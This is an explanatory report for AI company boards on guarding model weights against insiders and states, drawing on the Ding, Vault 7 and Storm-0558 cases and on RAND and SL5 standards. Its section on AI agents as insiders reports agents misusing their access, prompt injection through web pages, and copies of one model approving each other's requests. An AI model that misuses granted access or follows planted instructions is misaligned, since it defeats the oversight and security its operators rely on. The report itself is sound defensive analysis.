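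Google's decisive mistake was to accept an explanation for Ding's suspicious upload before checking it. Investigators had a record of his network activity, and searching it would probably have been quick. The three-week delay made little difference in this case because the documents had been taken long before. If Ding had been copying weights, the delay could have given him time to finish.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the trade-secret verdicts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one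 day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The prison term was above the usual range of zero to six months, a range the judge thought too lenient (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

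The outcome makes prison look like a weak deterrent, since somebody who could sell a leading model for millions might accept the risk of a year in jail. It also means that directors can't accurately cite Ding as a proven agent of a foreign state. On the evidence that survived, he was an ambitious engineer who wanted to start a company with his employer's designs. Many lists of insider types leave out that motive, perhaps because it is so common in the technology industry.

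Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If a disorganised thief can go undetected for 19 months at one of the world's most capable technology companies, a careful one could presumably do better. The weights would have been harder to take because they are too large for a notes application. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company handles suspicion than of how well Google guarded its models.

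Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could read much of the material anyway, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but a company's general counsel should still consider how the list of people with access to the weights would look in court.

### The CIA's lost tools

In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA found out in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material as Vault 7. An internal task force finished its review that October. The public saw none of it until June 2020, when Senator Ron Wyden included redacted portions in a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, according to Krebs on Security (2020).

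The unit that built the tools had skipped basic precautions. Employees shared administrator passwords and could use thumb drives without restriction, and the network had no internal barriers to keep them from tools they didn't need, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020). The unit did not monitor its users, so the CIA could not work out how much it had lost. Estimates ranged from 180 gigabytes (Infosecurity Magazine, *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”*) to 34 terabytes (The Hill, *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*), nearly 190 times as much. An AI company with records that poor could not tell whether a thief had taken a few documents or a complete model.

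The review found that the unit had "prioritized building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems". It had made no plans for what to do if the tools leaked. The task force wrote that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards it "knew were necessary" after breaches at other agencies, according to Washington Examiner's *Fixation on cyber weapons left CIA hackers vulnerable to leaks*.

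These failures are a decade old, and a frontier AI company that still shared administrator passwords would have very poor security. The reason for them is more relevant today. The CIA had money, legal powers and more experience of spies than any company, yet a talented team under pressure to deliver neglected security until it was too late. Researchers at an AI company racing to release its next model are under the same kind of pressure.

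### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to let fewer people read the weights. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one employee in a thousand would try to steal a model in any given year. A company that gives 2,000 people access should then expect two attempts a year, while one that gives 50 people access should expect one attempt every 20 years. Restricting access helps less against an intelligence service, which can choose whom to approach, but a security team can monitor 50 people much more closely than 2,000. The drawback is that researchers without access may have to wait for someone with access to do things they used to do themselves.

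Many of them don't have to wait if the company builds the copy-resistant interface in RAND's SL3 benchmark. A researcher submits an experiment, the server runs the model, and the researcher gets back answers, test scores or a graph. This works for most testing and much further training. It works less well when engineers have to repair the software that spreads the weights across thousands of chips, or want to try an experiment that the interface's designers didn't foresee. In those cases they need an exception or a colleague with time to extend the interface.

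The interface also needs a limit on its output. Otherwise, a researcher who is allowed to view any small part of the weights could request one part after another until they had the whole model.

Under multi-party authorisation, getting a second person's approval takes a few minutes when that person sits at the next desk, and much longer when a training run crashes at three in the morning. Its weakness is that colleagues like to be helpful. The employee who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for it, and people who will do that for a friend will probably also approve a request. The control works better when the second person belongs to another team, sees a written reason for each request and sometimes refuses.

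Monitoring has a statistical problem, because thieves are rare. Suppose that a company has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and that its software flags 90% of thieves but also, by mistake, 1% of honest employees. It will flag about 30 honest people, so the chance that any one flagged employee is the thief is

0.9 / (0.9 + 30) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Investigators who keep hearing innocent explanations will come to expect them. Interviews with the security department are also unpleasant, even for employees with nothing to hide. It is better to search a flagged person's past activity before talking to them. The search takes little time, doesn't require accusing anyone, and would have exposed Ding on 8 December.

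Vetting before hiring would probably not have caught him, because he had worked at Google for three years before he began. Repeated checks would have had a better chance, particularly if they covered outside business interests. To protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication only at their two highest levels. They think companies might need the government's help with some of this. Such vetting can add months to hiring, and a sought-after researcher can go to work for a competitor in that time.

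### Trust, openness and nationality

Many researchers dislike these controls, and some of their reasons are good.

Surveillance damages trust. Employees who feel like suspects may leave, and those who stay may be less willing to tell the security team that a colleague is behaving strangely. Security rules are less insulting if they bind the chief executive as well as the interns. They also protect honest employees. An engineer who can't copy the weights on their own is much less useful to a blackmailer, and the company can use a good log to clear someone of suspicion after a leak.

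A company can lock up the weights and still let its staff talk freely about them. The objection that security harms openness is therefore fairly weak for weights, although research does move faster when people can discuss their work, and safety researchers do need to examine the models closely. A more serious worry is that a company will use its monitoring to find out which employee spoke to a journalist or a regulator. A board can reduce that danger by giving staff a protected way to reach directors, and by forbidding the security team to search for whistle-blowers without the board's consent. A whistle-blower needs a few documents and has no reason to copy the model.

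Keeping Chinese researchers away from the weights would be poor security, and American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Ding's case will tempt some companies to do it because he is a Chinese citizen, but his trick with the notes application would have worked for an American engineer too. The CIA employs only American citizens and investigates them at length, yet one of its employees still took the Vault 7 material. A company that treats a large part of its research staff as suspects will also lose good people and give others a grievance.

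Foreign governments put more pressure on some employees than on others. Some governments can threaten a researcher's parents, and a company that refuses to discuss this leaves the researcher to face it alone. It is fairer to base controls on what a person can access, regardless of nationality, and to offer confidential help to anyone under pressure. Employees need to believe that reporting a threat won't end their careers. If the company's first reaction is to remove the person who reported it from the project, the next person who is threatened will keep quiet.

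### What the weights controls leave exposed

Ding took documents, so even perfect security for the weights would not have stopped him. It also would not protect what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Their July 2026 study describes 44 attack vectors against such know-how and five levels of protection.

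These techniques are valuable because a thief could use them to train future models more cheaply, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who obtained a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing.

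Ideas are also harder to guard than weights. An idea worth millions may fit in one sentence, which an employee can let slip at a conference without noticing. Output rate limits can't prevent this, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, information and systems so that few employees know the whole picture.

The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to counter insider threats, and the researchers think companies can probably reach it while still looking like companies. At the top two levels, staff might work in isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals. These rules are likely to hinder research more than rules for protecting weights do, because they affect conversations and documents as well as a set of servers. For example, a researcher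 who doesn't know what another team has tried may spend a month repeating its failures.

A company has to protect both its weights and its know-how. The study treats a suitable level of weight security as the foundation for the rest, partly because anyone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques. The weights should come first, but directors should not assume that the company's research is secure because they are told the weights are.

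### AI agents as insiders

Companies now have to count AI agents as insiders in their security plans, because they give agents accounts, let them read internal code and have them start jobs on the same machines researchers use. An agent can misuse this access even when no person is trying to steal anything, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, which has much the same effect as deceiving an employee.

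Several of the usual defences against insiders work badly against AI agents. Background checks and the threat of prison have no effect on software, and one flaw in a model may affect a thousand agents at once. If two copies of the same model approve each other's requests, the company has in effect one approver. Narrow permissions and output rate limits still work, since they don't depend on whether the account's user is trustworthy. A company can also withdraw an agent's access overnight more easily than a senior researcher's.

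### What a director should obtain

A director needs only a few facts to see whether management has the insider risk under control, and a competent security team should be able to supply them within days:

- **How many people can read the full weights of the newest model?** The figure should include suppliers' staff and administrators who could grant themselves access. The same figure for a year earlier shows whether access is shrinking or growing.
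- **How many automated accounts can do so?** This covers ordinary programs, such as the one that makes backups, as well as AI agents. Each account should have a named person who answers for it.
- **How many access requests did the second approver refuse last year?** If the answer is none out of several thousand, the approval is probably a formality.
- **After the last serious alert about an employee, how long did it take to search that person's full history?** At Google it took about three weeks from the interview.
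- **How soon does access to the weights end when someone resigns?** Ding gave notice on 26 December 2023, and Google cut off his network access about three days later, for a different reason.

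## Can a company keep its weights from a determined state?

Today a frontier AI company probably can't keep its weights from a leading state that makes stealing them a top priority. Linwei Ding acted mostly for himself and used the access his job at Google gave him, but an intelligence service can recruit someone like him while also breaking into a supplier, tapping a cable and keeping fifty hackers on the problem for two years. A company has a better chance against a state's more routine operations, but that chance depends on buildings, chips and staff that take years to get ready.

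### What a state has that a gang lacks

A state can keep trying for years because its intelligence officers are paid whether or not an operation succeeds, while a criminal gang has to make money and will usually look for an easier target if one holds out for three months. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group with ties to the Chinese government, has been active since about 2000, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of American officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The security industry links Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to a 2011 theft from RSA, a maker of login devices. In 2023 the group was still looking for ways to pass as a legitimate user.

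The RSA theft also shows why states attack suppliers. Tens of millions of people used RSA's devices to log in at work, and the intruders stole the secret keys behind the codes that the devices generated. By attacking one supplier, they weakened the defences of many workplaces. An AI company depends on suppliers of chips, cloud services and software. A state can also order companies on its territory to help it.

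A gang with one good zero-day, a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about, has to use it sparingly because the vendor will fix the flaw once a defender notices it. A state with many zero-days can lose one and use another. Where hacking fails, it can also send people, including employees planted at the company.

A state already has most of what it needs for an attack before it picks the target. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency has spent $500 million over ten years on hacking tools, wiretaps and trained staff, and that attacking one more company costs it an extra $2 million. The attack is worthwhile for the agency if the weights are worth more than $2 million to it, whereas a gang starting from nothing would have to spend something closer to $500 million. A company therefore can't assume that the expense of a sophisticated attack will protect it from a state.

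States do have limits, because every use of a secret tool risks exposing it and even the largest agency can treat only a few operations as top priorities.

### The key to Microsoft's email

When someone logs in to an email service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a piece of data that shows the mail servers who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret *signing key*, and the mail servers admit anyone whose token carries a valid signature. A thief who has the key can forge a token for any user.

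Storm-0558 had a key of this kind, which Microsoft had created in 2016. In May and June 2023 the group used it to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software also let it open business and government accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the group could have entered almost any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

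The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day a rule they had written set off several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft gave only to customers who paid for a premium service. Earlier alerts had been false alarms, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices. Microsoft took ten days to discover that they were signing authentication tokens with its own key.

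Microsoft could not explain how the group got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a secret quantum computer, and were still working through them nine months later. They lacked the logs that would have shown what happened. Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, after getting in through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft thought the two intrusions were probably connected but had no specific evidence of it.

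On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation anyway, saying that a system crash in 2021 had left the key in a file of diagnostic data and that the intruders had most probably taken it from there. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no such file containing the key. It admitted this to the Review Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believe that a company has found the cause of a breach will also believe that it has fixed the vulnerability.

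Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It replaced these consumer keys by hand, and after the process led to a major outage that year, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no alert for aging keys. Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, and Google had redesigned its login systems after the 2009 attack. The Review Board called the intrusion preventable. Directors should therefore be slow to accept "it was a nation-state" as a full explanation of a breach, because even a group with two decades of experience can benefit from neglected maintenance.

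The Review Board's first recommendation was that Microsoft's chief executive and directors address the company's security culture themselves, publish a plan of reforms with dates, and hold leaders at every level accountable for carrying it out. It also advised Microsoft's leadership to consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved, which would be equivalent to an AI company delaying a model.

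The Review Board also recommended that all cloud providers log every access to their most powerful keys, and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. The same practice would suit weights well. A company that keeps its logs of access to weights for only 30 days may discover a theft and never learn how it happened.

Microsoft was able to cancel the stolen key, but an AI company has no way to cancel stolen weights. Weights are harder to steal, though, because they take up terabytes, while a signing key takes up less space than a page of text and can be copied quickly over almost any connection. The keys that decrypt the weights are as small as Microsoft's and need equally strict protection.

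### Distillation is a different problem

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, is easily confused with spying. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

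The people who distil a company's model are its customers, although often dishonest ones. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Distillation is also common and often legitimate. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash, and that academics use the method in research. A company therefore has to work out which customers are copying its model and which are just using it heavily.

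| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | An exact copy | An imitation, usually weaker |
| Models at risk | All of them, including unreleased ones | Only models that answer outsiders' questions |
| Way in | An intrusion or an insider | Customer accounts, many of them false |
| What helps | Isolated networks, vetted staff, limits on outgoing data | Identity checks on customers, monitoring of how they use the model, sanctions |
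| What the company can see | Possibly nothing | The requests, in its own records |

Defences against weight theft do little against distillation, and vice versa. Ten billion tokens of text come to roughly 40 gigabytes, or 2% of a two-terabyte model, and they leave through the same channel as every other customer's answers. A limit on outgoing data that would make stealing the weights very slow would therefore hardly affect distillation. Likewise, closing 24,000 false accounts does not stop an intruder who has an administrator's password. The legal remedies also differ. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes that the American government consider putting offending companies on its export blacklist and assess the case for sanctions. Those measures could hurt a company that wants to buy chips and sell products openly, but an intelligence service would have little reason to care.

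RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes distillation, so a manager can reasonably report on it under weight security. But a board that hears about a large and successful campaign against Chinese copying through distillation may mistake it for progress against Chinese spies. Separate reports and budgets would prevent that.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

A company relies less on software and more on physical barriers to defend against a state's ordinary operations (SL4) and its top-priority operations (SL5). The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public description of SL5.

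The draft requires all work on the protected models to happen on a network with no outside connections. A zero-day is much less useful against a machine that the attacker can't reach. The network may join several sites, including offices, but every link between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's product doesn't expose the traffic. The rules are tighter for the weight enclaves, which hold the weights. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. If engineers need to move more data out of an enclave than its output limit allows, they must carry it on encrypted disks.

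An attacker who can't break in over the internet may try to enter the building. The draft therefore borrows from the American government's standard for rooms where its staff handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and there are normally no windows. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that equipment gives off, because a skilled eavesdropper can recover data from them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned from the room.

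The people allowed into the secure areas then become the obvious target. Everyone in the company fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government security clearances. Staff in the top two of the draft's five tiers are also interviewed, as are their referees. Only the top tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of its members must be present at all times. The company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months, most often for the people with the most access.

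The last part is the hardware: the chips should detect tampering and keep the weights hidden even from the computer they are plugged into. Thiergart and colleagues found that the chips on sale don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and their commercial security design doesn't cover physical attacks. So in March 2026 a company could not have bought off-the-shelf hardware that met the draft.

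All of this applies only to the models the company itself designates as needing SL5. A director should ask for that list and for any models that management considered but left off.

### How long would the copying take?

An output rate limit gives a defender something rare in security, a protection whose effect a director can work out on paper. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second the copying takes

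16,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

At one megabit a second it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The extra time is valuable mainly because the company may notice the theft. If it had a 2% chance of noticing each day (an invented figure), its chance would be about 4% over 44 hours and about 98% (1 − 0.98^185) over 185 days. This assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others, which is false if the intruders have kept the monitoring from detecting them at all. Even then, the thief gets the model half a year late, when a newer one may have replaced it.

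A tight limit also restricts honest users. If a model sends each person 50 tokens (about 1,600 bits) a second, a one-megabit connection can serve roughly 600 people at once and a 100-megabit connection roughly 60,000. The tighter limit could suit a research group but not a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to serve more people within the limit, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave.

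A public service normally runs in many places, so the limits at each site add up. If ten sites each have a one-megabit limit, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in under 19 days. Management should therefore report the total for every exit from every system that holds the same weights. A limit also needs a wide margin, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a thief who compresses the weights may need to move much less data than the original file contains.

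The limit does not stop somebody from walking out with the disks. SL5 makes this risk harder to manage in one respect, because it makes carrying encrypted disks between buildings routine. The company therefore needs to know where every disk is, who has it and when it arrived.

### Why SL5 by 2029 needs decisions now

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A company that wanted SL5 in effect at the start of 2029 would need its building, chips and vetted staff more or less ready by mid-2028.

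Chips have the least flexible schedule. Security features take years to develop, and designers have to include them before they send the final design to the factory. A customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Shielding is easiest to install during a building's construction. Vetting staff also takes time, because someone has to interview them and their referees and resolve the doubtful cases.

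The draft mainly concerns a company that is close to automating AI research, whose models would be extremely valuable to a rival state. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the model that most needs SL5 could exist some months before SL5 does. If a company plans to build such a model, its board should know now what the company will do with it until SL5 exists.

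No company can provide everything SL5 needs on its own. Private investigators can use only the records the law lets them see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state that trains its recruits. Governments also control some of the best equipment, including NSA-certified encryption devices that only public bodies and their contractors may use. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign service is preparing an attack, but they can't tell company staff who lack clearances.

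*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, calls for the American government to fill these gaps with a national programme lasting two to three years. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's top-priority operations. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Four times a year, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, since commercial testers can't imitate a state nearly as well.

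A government can also threaten to retaliate. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures, and the experts rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important. It was not among the ten most cost-effective measures, a ranking that took into account how hard each would be to carry out. Only 14 people took part in the main workshop, and several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The result still makes sense, because a company can make an attack harder but can't lawfully punish a foreign state for trying.

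Directors would have to consider that Nevo's plan gives a government physical control of the company's most valuable asset, its best model, by keeping it in a government building. Some foreign customers would object, and some of the company's own researchers might too. The plan doesn't help companies outside the United States unless their own governments do something similar.

### What it costs in speed

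Much of the burden of SL5 is lost research time. A researcher who wants to work on a protected model has to travel to a secure room and can't make video calls there. New data from outside waits in a separate area while software screens it for hidden attacks and people review anything flagged. An engineer can't go into a secure area alone at night to repair a broken machine.

The rule that keeps each enclave in one building could be far more limiting. A company that trains a model across several sites must constantly move large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, it would have to carry anything above the output limit on disk. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates by disk once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may prove infeasible. If a company's next model needs more chips than one building can hold, SL5 might prevent the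 company from training it.

Running a finished model is easier to secure than training a new one, because the software doesn't need to change every day. The sites RAND has designed for this purpose take advantage of that by using fixed software, limited connections and devices that let data flow in only one direction. A company could therefore protect a finished model at SL5 while training others at a lower level, but each model's weights would be exposed until its training ended.

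The burden of isolation also depends on how the company earns its money. A model that serves millions of customers can hardly run on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can automate research, most of a model's value will come from work inside the company. If so, isolation will be much less of a burden than it is today. Their draft also lets AI models run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where the rules on new code are looser.

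### Is it possible, and is it worth it?

The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation have a reasonable case. The defender has to cover every route to the weights for as long as the model matters, while the attacker needs only one and can spend years looking for it. A model in daily use also has to exist in readable form on chips that people maintain. Thiergart and colleagues don't claim to have solved this in the SL5 draft, which leaves open whether private vetting is good enough and whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

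The Microsoft case offers some evidence for both sides. It suggests that states often succeed because of mistakes that a careful company could avoid. But the public knows about the case only because the State Department detected the intrusion, and the best operations have presumably gone undetected.

Probably no company can guarantee keeping out the most capable states, but the higher security levels can still be worth the money. A state can run only a few top-priority operations, so a company that can stop the ordinary ones forces it to choose between the company's weights and another target it badly wants. Many states couldn't mount a top-priority operation of that quality, so SL4 would keep out most of the world's intelligence services even if it failed against the best two or three.

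Other critics accept that SL5 might work but think it costs too much. Nevo acknowledges that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. If it falls behind, a less careful company will have the leading model, and a state can steal that one instead. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every company, and for governments to pay part of the cost. It is a weaker argument for one company to do nothing, because a state that steals the company's leading model also takes away the lead the company was trying to protect.

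Both Nevo and the task force answer the objection about cost by separating preparation from use. A company can reserve a suitable site, agree security features with its chip supplier and start vetting staff before it moves any researcher into a windowless room. Preparation still costs money, and some of it will be wasted if the company never needs SL5. Whether it is worth the money depends mostly on how likely the company is to build, before 2030, a model that a leading state would make a top priority. Companies whose own leaders predict automated AI research by 2028 can hardly argue that this chance is negligible. A director who puts it at one in five should probably approve the early steps, because otherwise the company could have such a model and no way to protect it for two or three years.

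### The choice for the board

A board that pays for the security level a planned model needs should then ask for a schedule that starts with the slowest items, and find out which of them depend on a government that hasn't yet agreed to help. If a company has budgeted for SL4 but has neither ordered suitable chips nor found a site for the building, it has only shown that it intends to reach SL4.

The board can also limit what the company builds. The company might put off training a model with a particular dangerous ability until the protection exists, or train it but keep the only copy in one isolated place and not offer it to the public. Either choice costs revenue, and competitors may not do the same. But the company needs nobody else's permission, and the limit takes effect much sooner than a new data centre would.

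The board can instead accept that a capable state could probably take the weights, and go ahead. Boards may already be doing this without having decided to, because nobody puts the risk to them in those words. If the board accepts the risk, the minutes should name the model and the states that could probably steal it, describe what they could do with it, and explain why the directors think the benefits justify the danger to people outside the company. The acceptance should expire when the company starts to train a more capable model, so that the directors have to decide again.

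## What evidence would confirm or refute a security claim?

A board that accepts the risk from leading states usually does so because it believes less capable attackers would fail, and that belief needs checking too. The evidence is stronger when the people who gather it don't answer to management, and when they try to break a protection instead of reading a description of it.

### Dashboards and certificates

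Most directors see a dashboard of figures and coloured lights that the security team prepares every quarter. It might give the share of staff who have finished their training and the share of planned controls that are in place. Some of these figures are useful. For example, RAND's SL3 benchmark allows two days to install critical updates on staff devices and seven days on production systems, and a dashboard can show whether the company meets those deadlines. But management chooses what to measure and the point at which a light turns red, and a dashboard can't count copies of the weights that nobody knows about.

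Certificates bring in somebody from outside. Directors will mostly hear about four schemes:

- A *SOC 2* report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period of months.
- *ISO 27001* is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means that the company has an organised way of finding and treating its security risks.
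- *FedRAMP* is the American government's programme for approving the cloud services that its agencies use.
- *CMMC* is the American defence department's scheme for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

A company that can't get a clean SOC 2 report is unlikely to keep out a criminal gang. A clean report is much weaker evidence of good security, partly because the company largely decides which systems a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit covers. A certificate for the public chat service can be accurate even if it doesn't cover the research cluster. Directors should check the scope before relying on a report or certificate.

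RAND's security levels draw on the two government schemes. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures in CMMC's highest level, and the SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standard. Each is one of many requirements, so a company with FedRAMP High approval may still lack the hardware limit on outgoing data that SL4 also includes.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier companies publish their ISO and SOC 2 certificates. It reports little evidence of independent checks on the companies' wider governance, or on whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

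### What the standards leave out

Even a certificate with the right scope may rest on a standard written for other kinds of computing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. The think tank concludes that none of these standards was designed with AI training in mind, though it regards many of their controls as essential groundwork.

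Security staff in an ordinary data centre concentrate on the traffic that enters and leaves, which they can inspect with devices at the boundary. In a training cluster, an enormous volume of data passes between the chips, over links where no device can inspect it. Monitoring tools that work well in an office network may not keep up. An investigation may also mean halting a training run, and the cost of the lost computing time gives staff a reason to wait for more proof.

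The gap most directly relevant to theft concerns *checkpoints*, which are portable copies of the model that software saves regularly during a long training run so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The foundation finds that existing standards don't do enough to control access to checkpoints, and it recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. Without that requirement, an auditor could properly pass a company that guards its finished model closely but keeps recent checkpoints with its ordinary backups.

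Administrators' tools are another weak point. Staff can restart or update servers remotely through small built-in controllers, and other software assigns jobs across the cluster. An intruder who takes over this *management plane* can spread from machine to machine, so the foundation wants companies to protect it as strictly as anything they own. The foundation also says that buyers have little power to demand better security because few companies make the specialised hardware, and that standards outside classified work rarely deal adequately with stray electronic signals.

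For now, companies must either treat an AI cluster like any other data centre or improvise their own controls, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess security consistently. The foundation suggests they start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and write down where AI clusters need something different.

NIST has begun to write such adaptations itself, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. In January, NIST (2026) outlined five volumes. The first is an overview, and the second is for organisations that use predictive AI, for example to screen job applicants. The volume for AI developers, which matters most for weights, is fourth. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

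The outline also assumes the AI systems are "moderate" impact, the middle of NIST's three categories, although NIST says it will revisit this. The foundation starts one category higher, which seems right for a model whose theft could help somebody build a weapon. So if a CISO says the company follows NIST's AI overlays, the board should ask which volume that means, whether it is final, and which category the company started from. RAND's SL3 control set is a better checklist in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the SL5 draft, also argue that frontier AI needs its own data-centre standards and that these must be easy to update.

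### Attempts to steal the weights

Penetration testers try to break in, so they provide better evidence than a review of documents does. RAND expects an accredited outside firm to test the system even at SL2. At SL3 it expects continuous testing, including attempts to get into the buildings. These tests are limited by the scope that the company and the testers agree on beforehand. If the scope excludes suppliers' software, the testers won't try the route that Cathedral's agents took into Anthropic's business systems. Directors can therefore learn more from what a test excluded than from its findings.

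For a red team, whose goal is the weights themselves, RAND sets demanding conditions at SL3:

- The team comes from outside and is extremely capable, with a record of finding and exploiting serious flaws. RAND mentions experience at places such as Google's Project Zero, a group that hunts for zero-days.
- It has enough money to carry out complicated attacks.
- It sees the system's design and its code.
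- It receives employee credentials, so that it can test what an insider could do.
- It gets any further access it asks for, if that lets it test another part of the system.
- It pays special attention to the interface to the weights and to the system that checks who may use it.

Giving the testers designs and passwords is fair, though an executive may object, because a real attacker could spend a year learning how the system works or could be an employee who already knows. It is also cheaper than paying the testers to spend that year. Directors can also compare the test's budget with the threat, since three consultants with three weeks can't imitate an OC3 operation with ten professionals and $1 million.

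Under RAND's scoring rule, testers try each of SL3's two independent layers separately, and the whole system fails if either layer fails. Management may report as good news that "the team got past the first layer, but the second stopped it," even though the company failed the test under this rule.

A failed attack proves little, because the testers may have missed a weakness that a thief would find. Suppose a director thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a flaw through which a criminal syndicate could take the weights. If the flaw exists, a well-funded red team would find it 60% of the time, and a three-week test would find it 10% of the time. (All three figures are invented.) If the red team comes back with nothing, her estimate should be

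(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

If the three-week test finds nothing, her estimate falls only to 47%, so the company has paid to learn almost nothing. But if either team gets the weights, she knows the flaw exists. If the cheaper team succeeds, the news is worse, because it suggests the flaw was easy to find.

After a successful attack, management will usually fix the flaw and report the matter closed. But a system with one serious flaw may well have others, so a different team should attack it again after the repair.

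A long run of clean reports from a red team can also mean that the rules limiting its tests are too tight. Directors can check by asking what access the team requested and management refused. The company can make the exercise safer by having the team steal a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights and kept in the same kind of storage.

### Searching for someone already inside

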